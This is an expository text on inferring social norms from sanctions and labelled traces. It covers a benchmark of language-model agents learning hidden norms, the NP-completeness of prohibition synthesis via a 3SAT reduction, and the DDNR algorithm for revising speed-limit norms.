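Sanctions are more specific evidence than outcomes because they can identify both the agent and the moment of the violation. In the collision with the deer, a public reprimand for driver A would settle who was to blame. It would also mean that the community already had a norm about following distance.

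*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can learn from such reprimands. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten agents, including the newcomer, live under one hidden norm. Some of the 50 norms regulate access to an area or the order in which agents take seats, and others prescribe the shape of a queue. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that a language model cannot succeed by recalling familiar conventions. Agents are always physically able to violate the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone immediately marks the offender.

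The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm while it pursues its own goals. The researchers then freeze its stated belief about the norm and test it in new episodes, where it succeeds only if it completes its task without violating the norm. The best of the seven language models they tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes on the layout where it had learned and 51.3% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% on the familiar layout. When the researchers told it the norm, it reached 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

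The models learned mostly from sanctions they received, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others act without being sanctioned. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to stay more than six cells from members of other groups. It kept this inference for 56 steps, during which other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned. It revised the inference only after it was sanctioned itself.

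The simulation sanctions every violation and nothing else, so a single unpunished move would have been enough to refute the belief. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities may give noisy feedback and have several norms that change over time. People overlook some violations and punish behaviour that no norm forbids, so a learner outside the simulation would have to weigh many sanctioned and unsanctioned cases, much like a learner with inconsistent labels.

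## Finding a prohibition that fits every trace

Suppose an evaluator has labelled a log and no trace appears with both labels. The designer now wants a prohibition that fits perfectly, meaning that every negative trace violates it and no positive trace does. In their complexity paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues call this the prohibition synthesis problem. Given a finite list of basic facts and a finite set of labelled traces, the problem is to decide whether any formulas for the condition, the target and the deadline together give a perfect fit. Sometimes none do, as with the two traces that differ only in a repeated first state. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every log.

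### Choosing three sets of states

Since choosing a prohibition means choosing three sets of states, the complexity paper restates the problem in terms of a condition set, a target set and a deadline set. Only the recorded states matter for the fit, and the length of a formula for a set of them grows only in proportion to the size of the set. The three sets must meet two requirements:

- Every negative trace contains a state from the condition set and, at the same position or later, a state from the target set, with no deadline state strictly between them.
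- Wherever a positive trace contains such a pair, there is a deadline state strictly between the two.

The truck log contains six different states. For the prohibition (p ∧ q, p ∧ q ∧ r, ¬p), the condition set consists of {p, q} and {p, q, r}, the target set contains only {p, q, r}, and the deadline set consists of { }, {q} and {q, r}.

Each state can be in or out of each of the three sets, so there are eight options per state. Six states give 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations, which a computer can try in moments. A log with 100 different states gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try, so a practical method would have to avoid testing most of them.

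### What "NP-complete" means

Prohibition synthesis is a decision problem, meaning every input has a yes-or-no answer. In complexity theory, a method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Trying all combinations of three sets takes much longer, because each additional state multiplies the work by eight.

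Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A Sudoku, for example, may take a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid takes seconds (Axios, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026). NP is the class of decision problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Prohibition synthesis is in NP because a program given the three sets only needs to run the violation test on each trace.

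A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. This question, P versus NP, was still open when Axios reported on it at the end of November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just published proofs of a related conjecture about algebraic computations, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this conjecture does not settle P versus NP. Even a proof that P equals NP might not lead to a method fast enough to use.

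### Forbidding single states is easy

Some restricted versions of prohibition synthesis are easy. One is the case where the rule is always in force and never expires, so the designer only has to choose which states to forbid. Dell'Anna and colleagues do not discuss this case, but a short argument shows why it is easy.

The designer cannot forbid a state that occurs in a positive trace, because that trace would then violate the rule. No positive trace contains any of the other states, so she forbids them all and checks whether each negative trace contains at least one. If a negative trace contains none, all its states also occur in positive traces, and no rule of this kind can exclude it without also excluding a positive trace.

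In the truck log, {p, q, r} is the only recorded state that occurs in no good trace, and both bad traces contain it. The test therefore finds the ban on large goods vehicles exceeding 15 mph on the steep stretch.

The designer may not want to forbid so much. In the worst case, finding the smallest set of forbidden states that fits every trace is NP-hard, because it is the hitting set problem of choosing the fewest items that include at least one from each of several groups. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) face the same problem in designing laws that ban actions. In their example, three factories must each dump pollutant into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that assigns each factory its own day requires six bans, but banning a different factory on each day requires only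 three. They prove that finding the fewest bans is NP-hard in general and show how to use known approximation algorithms for it.

Forbidding single states does not work when the order of events matters. Let s be the state in which a car passes a sign, and t the state in which it drives at 60 km/h. If the traces (s) and (t) are good and (s, t) is bad, then forbidding either state would also rule out a good trace. A rule that comes into force at s and then forbids t fits all three traces.

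### Turning clauses into traces

Dell'Anna and colleagues use a reduction to show that the general problem is NP-complete. They give an efficient way to translate each instance of a known NP-complete problem into a set of labelled traces. The traces have a perfectly fitting prohibition exactly when the original instance has a solution, so a fast method for prohibition synthesis would also solve the original problem quickly.

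The original problem is a version of satisfiability, one of the first examples of a decision problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Satisfiability asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. In 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or negated variables with "or". An assignment has to make every clause true. The paper's example has two clauses:

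- x1 or x2 or not x3
- not x1 or not x2 or x4

Setting x4 to true and the other three variables to false satisfies both. The paper describes the translation in general terms. For this example, the translation works as follows.

The log uses ten states. Two of them, s and t, serve as the condition and the target. Each variable xi also has two states, ui and vi. If ui is in the deadline set, xi is true, and if vi is in the deadline set, xi is false. The traces must ensure that any prohibition that fits all of them makes a consistent choice for each variable and satisfies both clauses.

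| Purpose | Bad traces | Good traces |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the condition and target | (s, t) | (s), (t), and for each i from 1 to 4: (s, ui), (s, vi), (ui, t), (vi, t) |
| Choose a value for x1 | (s, v1, t, s, u1, t) | (s, v1, u1, t) |
| Choose a value for x2 | (s, v2, t, s, u2, t) | (s, v2, u2, t) |
| Choose a value for x3 | (s, v3, t, s, u3, t) | (s, v3, u3, t) |
| Choose a value for x4 | (s, v4, t, s, u4, t) | (s, v4, u4, t) |
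| x1 or x2 or not x3 | none | (s, u1, u2, v3, t) |
| not x1 or not x2 or x4 | none | (s, v1, v2, u4, t) |

The bad trace (s, t) must violate the prohibition, but neither state can be a violation on its own, because (s) and (t) are good traces. So s must be in the condition set and t in the target set. Since s activates the prohibition and (s, u1) is a good trace, u1 cannot be in the target set. It cannot be in the condition set either, because t is a target and (u1, t) is a good trace. The same reasoning excludes every other u and v state from both sets. The prohibition can therefore only have the form "after s, do not reach t until a deadline state has occurred", and it remains to determine which u and v states are deadlines.

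The bad trace (s, v1, t, s, u1, t) goes from s to t twice, once through v1 and once through u1. If both v1 and u1 were deadline states, the trace would comply, so at most one of them can be. In the good trace (s, v1, u1, t), at least one of them must be a deadline state to prevent a violation. The deadline set therefore contains exactly one of the two, which determines the value of x1.

**The clauses.** The good trace (s, u1, u2, v3, t) complies only if at least one of its three middle states is a deadline. This means that x1 is true, x2 is true or x3 is false, which is what the clause requires. The trace (s, v1, v2, u4, t) encodes the other clause in the same way.

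The deadline set {v1, v2, v3, u4} meets all these requirements. It corresponds to the assignment given above, in which x1, x2 and x3 are false and x4 is true. If the designer replaces v3 with u3, the good trace (s, u1, u2, v3, t) no longer contains a deadline, so it violates the rule. The corresponding assignment, with x1 and x2 false and x3 true, doesn't satisfy the clause. Of the 16 assignments, 12 satisfy both clauses, and the 12 matching choices of u and v states give a perfect fit.

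If no assignment satisfied the clauses, no prohibition would fit the log. The translation is efficient because the number of traces in the table grows in proportion to the number of variables and clauses. The published construction also includes good traces such as (u1) and (v1, u2), so its number of traces grows with the square of the number of variables. These additions are unnecessary because the other traces already keep the u and v states out of the condition and target sets.

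### Why the deadline is hard to choose

One step in the printed proof gives the wrong reason, though this does not affect the theorem. An assignment can be read off a deadline set only if ui and vi are not both in it. The bad trace (s, vi, t, s, ui, t) rules out their both being in the set, as the paper notes when it introduces the trace. In the proof, Dell'Anna and colleagues instead cite the good trace (s, vi, ui, t), but that trace would comply if both states were deadlines.

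In this log, the short traces fix the condition and the target, so only the deadline is hard to choose. The condition and the target are each easy to choose when the other two parts of the rule are fixed, by an argument that is not in the paper. If the target and the deadline are fixed, a trace violates the rule exactly when at least one condition state leads to a violation, so the designer can test each state separately. She includes every state that would not make a positive trace violate the rule, then checks whether every negative trace violates it. The same procedure finds the target when the condition and the deadline are fixed.

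This does not work for the deadline, because adding a deadline state can make both positive and negative traces comply. The choice would be easy if each negative trace had only one stretch from a condition state to a target state. The designer would keep every state on those stretches out of the deadline set, put all other states in, and check the positive traces. But (s, v1, t, s, u1, t) has two such stretches, and she has to decide which will count as the violation. Each decision affects which positive traces comply, so she cannot make the decisions one at a time.

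### How far the result extends

The reduction also works under the highway study's definition, in which a deadline at the condition or target state itself prevents a violation. Because of the trace (s, t), neither s nor t can then be a deadline state. A u or v state could now be in the condition or target set, but only if it is also a deadline state, and then it can neither start nor complete a violation. The deadlines must therefore satisfy the same constraints as before.

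The general problem remains hard even without "not", which the highway study leaves out of its language. If each of the ten states has a fact that is true only there, the designer can pick out any set of them with "or" alone. But traces in the reduction can repeat a state, as (s, v1, t, s, u1, t) repeats s, whereas a vehicle on the highway reaches a new kilometre in every state and so never returns to an earlier one. The proof therefore does not show whether the problem is hard for logs whose traces never repeat a state.

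NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and individual logs can be much easier. For example, the test for forbidding single states already solves the truck log. A designer could therefore try the easy cases first. In the highway study, Dell'Anna and colleagues instead use a polynomial-time heuristic, citing the complexity result as their reason. The heuristic looks for norms that fit better than the current one, even if they don't fit perfectly.

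Design-time methods, which start from a complete model of the system, vary more widely in difficulty. Finding a useful social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense is also NP-complete. In its review of later work, the complexity paper reports a polynomial-time method for some simple objectives. But if a norm must keep track of past events and achieve a temporal objective while agents pursue their own preferences, deciding whether one exists can take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

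### Obligations and small revisions

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding an obligation that fits every trace is also NP-complete. In this version of the reduction, s is the condition, t is the deadline, and the designer has to choose which u and v states the agent must reach in between. The example needs only 13 traces, because the short traces with a single u or v state are no longer needed.

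Swapping an obligation's required state and deadline turns it into a prohibition as the highway study defines one. The theorem about obligations therefore also implies that prohibition synthesis is NP-complete under that definition.

A designer often has an existing norm that people accept, and would like to change it as little as possible. The minimal revision problem adds the existing norm and a maximum distance m to the input. The problem is to decide whether some norm within distance m of the existing one fits perfectly. In the complexity paper, distance can be measured in different ways, as long as a program can compute it efficiently. One suggestion is to write each part of the norm as a list of alternatives joined by "or" and count the alternatives added or removed.

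Suppose the existing rule for the steep street forbids all vehicles from exceeding 15 mph there, written (⊤, p ∧ r, ⊥). It forbids both bad traces, but also the good trace in which a lighter vehicle speeds. Replacing p ∧ r with p ∧ q ∧ r fixes this by limiting the rule to large goods vehicles. This revision has distance 2, because it removes one alternative and adds another. No revision with distance 1 works under the complexity paper's definition of violation.

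Minimal revision is NP-complete too. The proof sets m to the largest possible distance between two norms in the language, so every norm is within distance m of the existing one. The problem then reduces to whether any norm fits the traces perfectly, which is the original synthesis problem. Starting from an existing norm therefore does not make the search easy in general. However, the proof relies on a large m, so it does not show that the problem remains hard when the designer will accept only one or two changes.

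### Using several norms

Sometimes no single prohibition fits every trace. Suppose drivers must not exceed 80 km/h after a rain warning and must not overtake after a roadworks sign. They may overtake after the rain warning and exceed 80 after the roadworks sign. Write a for passing the rain warning, b for exceeding 80, c for passing the roadworks sign and d for overtaking. The bad traces are (a, b) and (c, d), and the good ones are (a), (b), (c), (d), (a, d) and (c, b). To catch both bad traces, a single rule would need a and c in its condition set and b and d in its target set. That rule would also forbid the good traces (a, d) and (c, b). Two prohibitions, one for each sign, fit all the traces.

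The problem in the complexity paper is to decide whether a set of at most m norms can fit a log, meaning that each negative trace violates at least one norm and no positive trace violates any. The paper's formula for the number of conceivable norms gives 1,536 for the truck vocabulary. This is far too low because the formula triples the number of options for each part of a norm instead of cubing it. Each of the three parts can be any of 256 different formulas, and the norm can be a prohibition or an obligation, which gives about 33.6 million combinations, although some have the same effect.

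The designer never needs more norms than there are negative traces. If some set of norms fits the log, she can keep one violated norm for each negative trace and discard the rest. The smaller set still fits, because removing norms cannot make a positive trace violate anything. The paper uses this bound in its proof that the problem with at most m norms is NP-complete. NP-hardness follows from the case m = 1, which is the original single-norm problem.

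If there is no limit on the number of norms, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The paper does not point this out, but the following procedure shows it. For each negative trace, a program goes through all pairs of positions i and j, with i ≤ j, and tests the narrowest prohibition that this pair would violate:

1. The condition is true only in the state at i, and the target only in the state at j.
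2. The deadline is true in every state except those that occur strictly between i and j.
3. If no positive trace violates this prohibition, the program adds it to the list and moves on to the next negative trace.
4. If every pair fails, the program reports that no set of norms fits the log.

The program can give up in the last step because, if any prohibition fits every trace, one of the narrow prohibitions does too. Suppose the negative trace violates some prohibition N at positions i and j, and no positive trace violates N. Then the state at i is in N's condition set, the state at j is in its target set, and no state between them is a deadline of N. Any trace that violates the narrow prohibition for i and j goes from the same first state to the same last state, and visits in between only states that occur there in the negative trace. That trace therefore also violates N, so it cannot be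 a positive trace. Allowing obligations would not change the answer, because the designer can rewrite any obligation as a prohibition.

A trace with ten states has 55 pairs of positions. For 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive traces of that length, the program needs at most 55 million violation tests, which is manageable. For the highway study's definition, the only change is that the deadline must also be false in the states at i and j.

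The procedure does not help with 3SAT because, as long as each clause contains three different variables, it finds a list of norms for the translated log whether or not the clauses are satisfiable. For example, one norm on the list forbids going from s to t through v1 alone, and the clause traces comply because they also pass through two other states. The designer can shorten the list by dropping unneeded norms, but finding the shortest list is NP-hard, since it would show whether one norm is enough.

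Learning temporal logic formulas from examples follows the same pattern. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) notes that a formula separating positive from negative examples can always be built from pairs of them, so researchers look for the smallest one. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) proves that this problem is NP-complete for several versions of the logic.

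### Norms that memorise the log

The unlimited list fits every trace because it memorises the bad ones. One bad trace in the truck log is {p, q}, {p, q, r}, {q}. The program first tries the opening state alone, which fails because a good trace contains the same state. It then tries the first two states together and accepts the resulting norm, which forbids a large goods vehicle from speeding on the steep stretch if it was there at a permitted speed in the previous state. The other bad trace also violates this norm, so the list classifies all five traces correctly.

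Suppose a truck is already speeding when it reaches the stretch, producing the trace {q, r}, {p, q, r}. This truck is probably at least as dangerous as the ones in the log, but the norm does not forbid its behaviour because it was never recorded on the stretch at a permitted speed. With longer traces and more facts, the norms become even more specific, and the list may contain a separate norm for almost every bad trace. Drivers could hardly learn such a list, and it would rarely apply to new behaviour.

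A single prohibition can also memorise the traces if its formulas consist of complete state descriptions, which list the false facts as well as the true ones. Suppose the designer adds the fact w, "the road is wet", and all five traces come from dry days. The complete description of the forbidden state is then p ∧ q ∧ r ∧ ¬w, so a truck could race down the street on a wet day without violating the norm. In general, such formulas are false in every state missing from the log, so an unseen state can never switch the prohibition on, violate it or switch it off.

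The shorter formula p ∧ q ∧ r also covers wet days and fits the log equally well. The designer has good reason to prefer it, since speeding trucks are unlikely to be safer in the rain, but this reason comes from her knowledge of roads, not from the traces. Even without w, two of the eight possible states are missing from the truck log: a lighter vehicle driving slowly on the stretch, and a lighter vehicle speeding elsewhere. Each can be in or out of each of the three sets, so every perfect fit on the recorded states can be extended in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Some of these extensions forbid lighter vehicles from driving slowly on the stretch.

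The language of the norms can prevent some of this memorising. The highway language describes speed only with "faster than x" facts and has no "not". A target copied from one speeding car therefore also covers all faster cars in the same situation, even at speeds that never occurred in the log.

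## Revising a prohibition approximately

Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prohibition fits a log perfectly is NP-complete, so in the highway study they look only for one that fits better than the norm already in force. Their algorithm, DDNR, starts from that norm and a set of labelled traces. The synthesis step generates variants of the norm, and the selection step keeps the variant with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces whose classification under the norm matches their label. DDNR runs in polynomial time but may miss a better norm, including a perfect one.

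Finding a perfect fit would still have been hard if the search had been limited to weaker versions of the existing norm. Dell'Anna (2021), in *Data-Driven Supervision of Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation with an earlier version of the algorithm, proves that this restricted problem is also NP-complete. The proof starts from a norm that forbids everything. Every prohibition is a weaker version of that norm, so the restriction rules out no candidates.

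### Four cars and a speed limit

A small invented log shows how the algorithm works. The norm in force is the highway rule (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7), which limits cars to 70 km/h in kilometres 2 to 6. Each car stays at 60 km/h except where the table gives a higher speed. The labels are based on an unspecified objective, not the study's combination of emissions and travel time.

| Car | Peak speed | Label | Norm in force | Revised norm |
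|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 in kilometre 3 | good | violates | complies |
| B | 120 in kilometre 4 | bad | violates | violates |
| C | 60 throughout | good | complies | complies |
| D | 125 in kilometre 8 | bad | complies | violates |

The norm in force classifies B's and C's journeys correctly. It wrongly forbids A's journey, and it wrongly allows D's because the limit has ended by kilometre 8. The revised norm in the last column, (km2 ∧ car, sp90, km9), raises the limit to 90 km/h, extends it by two kilometres and classifies all four journeys correctly.

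### Making a formula more or less specific

In DDNR, each part of a norm must be a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is one fact or several facts joined by "and". DDNR changes these lists with two procedures.

MoreSpec adds the same fact or combination of facts to every alternative, so the new formula can be true only in states where the old one was true. For example, sp70 becomes sp70 ∧ sp90, which means the same as sp90, because a car that exceeds 90 km/h also exceeds 70.

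LessSpec adds an alternative to the formula, so the new formula is true wherever the old one was and possibly elsewhere. For example, km7 becomes km7 ∨ km5. Position facts stay true for the rest of the journey, so km7 ∨ km5 is equivalent to km5.

A violation requires the condition and the target to be true and the deadline to be false. Making the condition or the target more specific therefore weakens the norm, while making the deadline more specific strengthens it. The examples in the table follow those in Dell'Anna's dissertation.

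| Change | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition more specific | weakens | a rule for all vehicles now covers only trucks |
| Condition less specific | strengthens | a rule for trucks now covers cars too |
| Target more specific | weakens | the limit for trucks rises from 36 to 54 km/h |
| Target less specific | strengthens | the limit for trucks falls from 54 to 36 km/h |
| Deadline more specific | strengthens | the rule ends at kilometre 10 instead of 9 |
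| Deadline less specific | weakens | the rule ends at kilometre 9 instead of 10 |

The designer tells DDNR whether to weaken, strengthen or alter the norm. Weakening and strengthening each use three of the six changes, and alteration uses all six. The norm for the four cars needs to be altered, because a weaker norm would still allow D's journey and a stronger one would still forbid A's. Either can classify at most three of the cars correctly.

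When a formula has several alternatives, MoreSpec can narrow all of them even if only one needs narrowing. Suppose the target forbids trucks from exceeding 36 km/h and cars from exceeding 54 km/h. Adding sp70 raises both limits to 70, even if only the limit for cars was too low. A second revision could restore the limit for trucks by adding "truck and over 36" as another alternative.

The 2021 version avoids this by splitting a norm into sub-norms, each with one alternative per part, and revising them individually. The split preserves the norm's meaning for conditions and targets but not for deadlines, although the dissertation treats it as exact. For example, a rule that ends at either of two signs ends at the first one a driver reaches. If each sign has its own sub-norm, one sub-norm stays in force until the driver has passed both signs.

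### Where the new facts come from

DDNR takes the facts it adds from states in the log. The facts for weakening come from traces that violate the norm and the facts for strengthening from compliant traces, because each revision can change the verdict only on those traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues define three sets of states for weakening and three for strengthening. The last column gives the kilometres in the four-car log whose states belong to each set.

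| Set of states | Traces | Which states | Supplies facts to make | Four-car log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition states (CS) | violating | the condition is true, and the target is true there or later, before any deadline | the condition more specific | A: 2–3, B: 2–4 |
| Prohibited states (PS) | violating | the target is true while the norm is in force | the target more specific | A: 3, B: 4 |
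| In-between states (CPS) | violating | strictly between a condition state and the violation | the deadline less specific | B: 3 |
| Outer prohibited states (OPS) | compliant | the target is true, but the norm is not in force | the condition less specific | D: 8 |
| Inner permitted states (IPS) | compliant | the condition has been true, and a deadline state follows | the target less specific | C and D: 2–9 |
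| Deadline states (DS) | compliant | the deadline is true for the first time since some state that met the condition | the deadline more specific | C and D: 7–10 |

DDNR narrows the condition by adding facts that were true in at least one state where the norm came into force and a violation followed. Adding a fact that was true in none of these states would stop the norm from applying to any recorded violation. In the four-car log, adding "truck" would do this, since only cars violated the norm.

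To widen the condition, DDNR searches for states in which a vehicle did the forbidden thing while the norm was not in force. If such a state met the condition, that state alone would be a violation, provided that the deadline was false there. The only such state in the log is D's in kilometre 8. Adding km8 to the condition has no effect, because the deadline km7 is also true in that state.

Facts from prohibited states describe existing violations in more detail, so the new target can cover only some of them. Inner permitted states contain behaviour that the norm allowed while it was in force and that a wider target could forbid.

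The deadline can be revised using a state that falls after the norm came into force but before the violation. If the norm expired in that state, the later behaviour would no longer violate it. Deadline states are those in which the norm expired. Requiring a further fact to be true before the norm expires can keep it in force for longer.

The revised norm for the four cars draws on two of these sets:

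- B's state in kilometre 4 is a prohibited state. B reached 120 km/h there, so every speed fact up to sp120 is true, including sp90. A's state in kilometre 3 could not have supplied sp90.
- The states of C and D in kilometres 9 and 10 are deadline states, and km9 is true in all of them.

The new deadline depends on the formal definition allowing more than one deadline state. The condition km2 ∧ car is still true in kilometres 8, 9 and 10, so each of those states counts as activating the norm again and ending it at once. If only the first state in which the limit ended were a deadline state, DDNR could use only the state in kilometre 7. No later position fact is true there, so the deadline could never move further down the road.

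The synthesis step ignores the labels, so DDNR collects facts from both A and B, although only A's verdict should change. The 2021 version uses the labels only for the deadline, which it makes less specific only if at least one in-between state belongs to a good trace. The only in-between state here belongs to B, whose trace is bad, so that version would not have tried an earlier deadline.

### Choosing a candidate

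A candidate norm combines one version each of the condition, the target and the deadline. For the four cars, either raising the limit to 90 or extending the deadline to kilometre 9 gives three correct verdicts, and doing both gives all four.

Many other candidates get all four right. A limit of 100 km/h would work, and so would a deadline at kilometre 10. DDNR could also keep the 70 km/h limit and start it at kilometre 4, since A was driving at 80 in kilometre 3. That norm, (km4 ∧ car, sp70, km9), allows any speed at the start of the highway and is stricter afterwards. Dell'Anna and colleagues give no rule for breaking such ties, but they suggest that a later version could consider how little a norm restricts agents, which a designer could use as a tie-breaker.

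The current norm stays among the candidates, as in the algorithm from Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues' *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*. The revised norm therefore never scores worse than the old one on the log, but it may do worse on new traffic.

Alteration includes every weakening and strengthening, so with an exhaustive search it fits the log at least as well as either. A designer may still prefer a narrower type. If she weakens a norm, for example, she can promise drivers that everything they were allowed to do before is still allowed.

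The dissertation suggests strengthening the norm if the bad traces it allows outnumber the good traces it forbids, and weakening it otherwise. The four-car log has one error of each kind, so the first revision weakens the norm, which corrects the verdict on A. The norm still wrongly allows D's journey, so the second revision strengthens it, which can be done by extending the deadline. In this case, two one-directional revisions achieve what a single alteration does.

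### The cap on combinations

A set of n facts has 2ⁿ possible combinations. In the four-car log, B's state in kilometre 4 contains 111 speed facts, from sp10 to sp120, so trying every combination is impossible. DDNR has to limit the number of combinations, and the designer chooses how.

In the highway experiments, the program sorts facts into groups, such as positions, speeds and vehicle types. It puts each group in order, keeps at most the first eight facts and forms all their combinations. Eight speeds have 256 combinations, counting the empty one, and the two vehicle types have four, so any formula has at most 1,024. MoreSpec starts with the lowest values and LessSpec with the highest, in order to try values close to those in the current norm first.

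The study describes the order as alphabetical, but its examples are in numerical order. Strict alphabetical order would put sp100 before sp41. The order also suits speeds better than following distances. A distance fact means "closer than x metres", so if the current norm forbids driving closer than 10 metres, the nearest weaker limit is 9, which a list starting with the lowest values puts near the end.

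Most of the combinations are redundant. "Over 80 and over 90" means the same as "over 90", so eight speed facts produce only eight different limits. One combination of vehicle types, "car and truck", is never true, and adding it to the condition disables the norm. After removing such duplicates, weakening a norm can produce at most 7,056 different norms (28 conditions × 28 targets × 9 deadlines), compared with about 268 million ways of writing them. In the experiments, alteration produced 218 candidates per norm on average and never more than 1,409.

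The cap can exclude the right norm. In an example from the study, the norm forbids speeds over 10 km/h, while journeys at 30 km/h are good and journeys over 40 km/h are bad. If the eight nearest speeds in the log run from 11 to 24 km/h, DDNR will never try a limit between 30 and 40 km/h, however well it would fit.

The four-car log has the same problem if the cap keeps only the eight speed facts just above the current limit, sp71 to sp78. Car A was driving at 80, so all these limits forbid its journey, and sp90 is not on the list. DDNR can still classify all four cars correctly, but only by starting the limit at kilometre 4. Suppose the log also contains a fifth car, labelled bad, which reached 120 in kilometre 2 and then drove at 60. A limit that starts at kilometre 4 would not forbid this car's journey. The best norm under the cap now classifies four of the five cars correctly, although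 (km2 ∧ car, sp90, km9) classifies all five correctly.

The speeds in the study's examples have gaps, such as 41, 44 and 50, which suggests that the program used only the highest speed fact in each state. There would then be only two new limits to try from the four-car log, 80 and 120, and the cap would make no difference. The limit of 120 fits the log but allows a car to drive at 115, a speed that was not recorded in the log. With 1,500 vehicles there are many more recorded speeds, so the cap matters again.

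Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest revising the norm several times, so that the limit can move further in small steps. This brought no further improvement in their experiments, possibly because each step has to improve accuracy by itself. Suppose very slow journeys are bad because they take too long. Raising the limit from 10 to 24 km/h then allows some of these bad journeys while still forbidding the good ones at 30 km/h. Accuracy falls, so DDNR keeps the old limit and never reaches 30 km/h.

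### Revising several norms

DDNR can revise several norms, such as a speed limit and a minimum following distance, separately or jointly. Separate revision runs both steps for each norm independently of the others. This is fast, but the errors can add up. If two norms each forbid a different tenth of the good journeys, together they forbid a fifth.

The study uses an artificial log of four traces to illustrate another problem. Revision weakens one norm until it allows all four traces and strengthens another until it forbids all four. The number of correct verdicts rises from three to four out of eight, but the number of traces on which both norms are right falls from one to zero.

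In joint revision, DDNR generates candidates for each norm, combines them and scores each combination as a whole. The score is a generalisation of accuracy to several verdicts per trace:

(1/|Γ|) · Σ |Yᵢ ∩ Zᵢ| / |Yᵢ ∪ Zᵢ|

Here |Γ| is the number of traces, Yᵢ is the set of correct verdicts on trace i, and Zᵢ is the set the norms produce. With two norms, a trace scores 1 if both verdicts are right, 1/3 if one is right and 0 if neither is. The study's reported averages seem to come from a slightly different calculation, in which a trace with one correct verdict scores 1/2 if it is good and 0 if it is bad.

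The score gives full credit for a bad trace only if the trace violates every norm. In the complexity paper, a bad trace needs to violate only one, which makes more sense when different norms address different dangers. By that criterion, the earlier pair of rules, against speeding after a rain warning and overtaking after a roadworks sign, sorts all eight traces correctly. But each bad trace violates only one of the rules, so the pair scores 0.83. Two copies of the rain rule score 0.875, although neither prohibits the overtaking.

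A designer with norms of this kind should use a different score. She could count a trace as violating if it breaks at least one norm, and then calculate ordinary accuracy. The rain and roadworks rules would then score 1, and the two copies would score 0.875. DDNR permits this because the designer can change the measure of fit.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of norms. With 218 candidates each, three norms have about ten million combinations and five have about 500 billion. DDNR therefore draws a fixed number k of combinations at random, scores them and returns the best, or the original norms if none is better.

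A sample of 300 combinations has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 1%. If only one combination in ten million fits well, even a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The experiments do not test how much sampling reduces accuracy, because they compare every candidate, including all pairs in the joint revision of two norms.

### Running time

Let λ be the largest number of states in a trace, |N| the number of norms and m the largest number of alternatives in any part of a norm. Let f be a polynomial that bounds the number of combinations of facts. Altering all the norms then takes time in the order of

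(6λ|Γ| + 3(m + 1)f(|Γ|)) · |N| + kλ|Γ|.

The term 6λ|Γ| covers collecting the six sets of states, each of which takes one pass through the log. The next term covers writing the new formulas, since alteration calls MoreSpec and LessSpec three times each. Both terms apply to every norm. The last term covers testing k combinations on the log. Strictly, it should also include the number of norms, because each norm in a combination needs its own verdict, but the total remains polynomial.

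A highway log has 1,500 traces of ten states each, or 15,000 states. Collecting the six sets means reading about 90,000 states. No norm in the experiments had more than 1,409 candidates, and testing that many means reading about 21 million states, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

The polynomial bound depends on both the cap and the sampling. Without the cap, the number of combinations of facts can grow exponentially. With the cap but without sampling, each of a norm's three parts has a polynomial number of versions, so the number of candidates for a single norm grows at most with the cube of that polynomial. However, an exhaustive joint search over several norms still takes time exponential in the number of norms.

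### Dependence on the starting norm and the log

DDNR needs an existing norm to revise. A designer without one could start from (⊤, ⊤, ⊥), which forbids everything, and weaken it. In principle, one revision could then produce any rule whose three parts are each a single combination of recorded facts. But under the cap, DDNR uses the current norm to choose which values to try first. Without a speed limit to start from, the first eight speeds tried might all be so low that nearly every vehicle exceeds them.

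The starting norm also restricts what one revision can do. Suppose a speed limit applies only to cars, but trucks cause the harm and fast cars are harmless. DDNR can extend the condition to trucks because trucks drive fast in some compliant traces. It cannot exempt cars in the same revision, because that would require adding "truck" to the condition or the target. Those facts come from violating traces, and only cars have violated the norm. Once the limit covers both types, trucks violate it too, and a second revision can restrict it to them.

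DDNR cannot give some starting norms a stricter target, because it takes the facts for one from compliant traces that reach the deadline after the norm has come into force. A speed limit with no deadline has no such traces, so DDNR cannot lower the limit, however many fast drivers caused harm. The always-in-force rule for the steep street has the same problem. The designer can avoid this by adding a deadline that vehicles actually reach, such as the last kilometre, but the inclusive definition then exempts that kilometre.

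If every vehicle complied, the three sets that supply facts for weakening are empty, so DDNR cannot loosen the norm. This is why a log from a road with a very low limit leads only to stricter proposals. DDNR can add only facts that appear in some recorded state. If no truck used the road during recording, no revision can include facts about trucks, even if the designer's vocabulary includes them.

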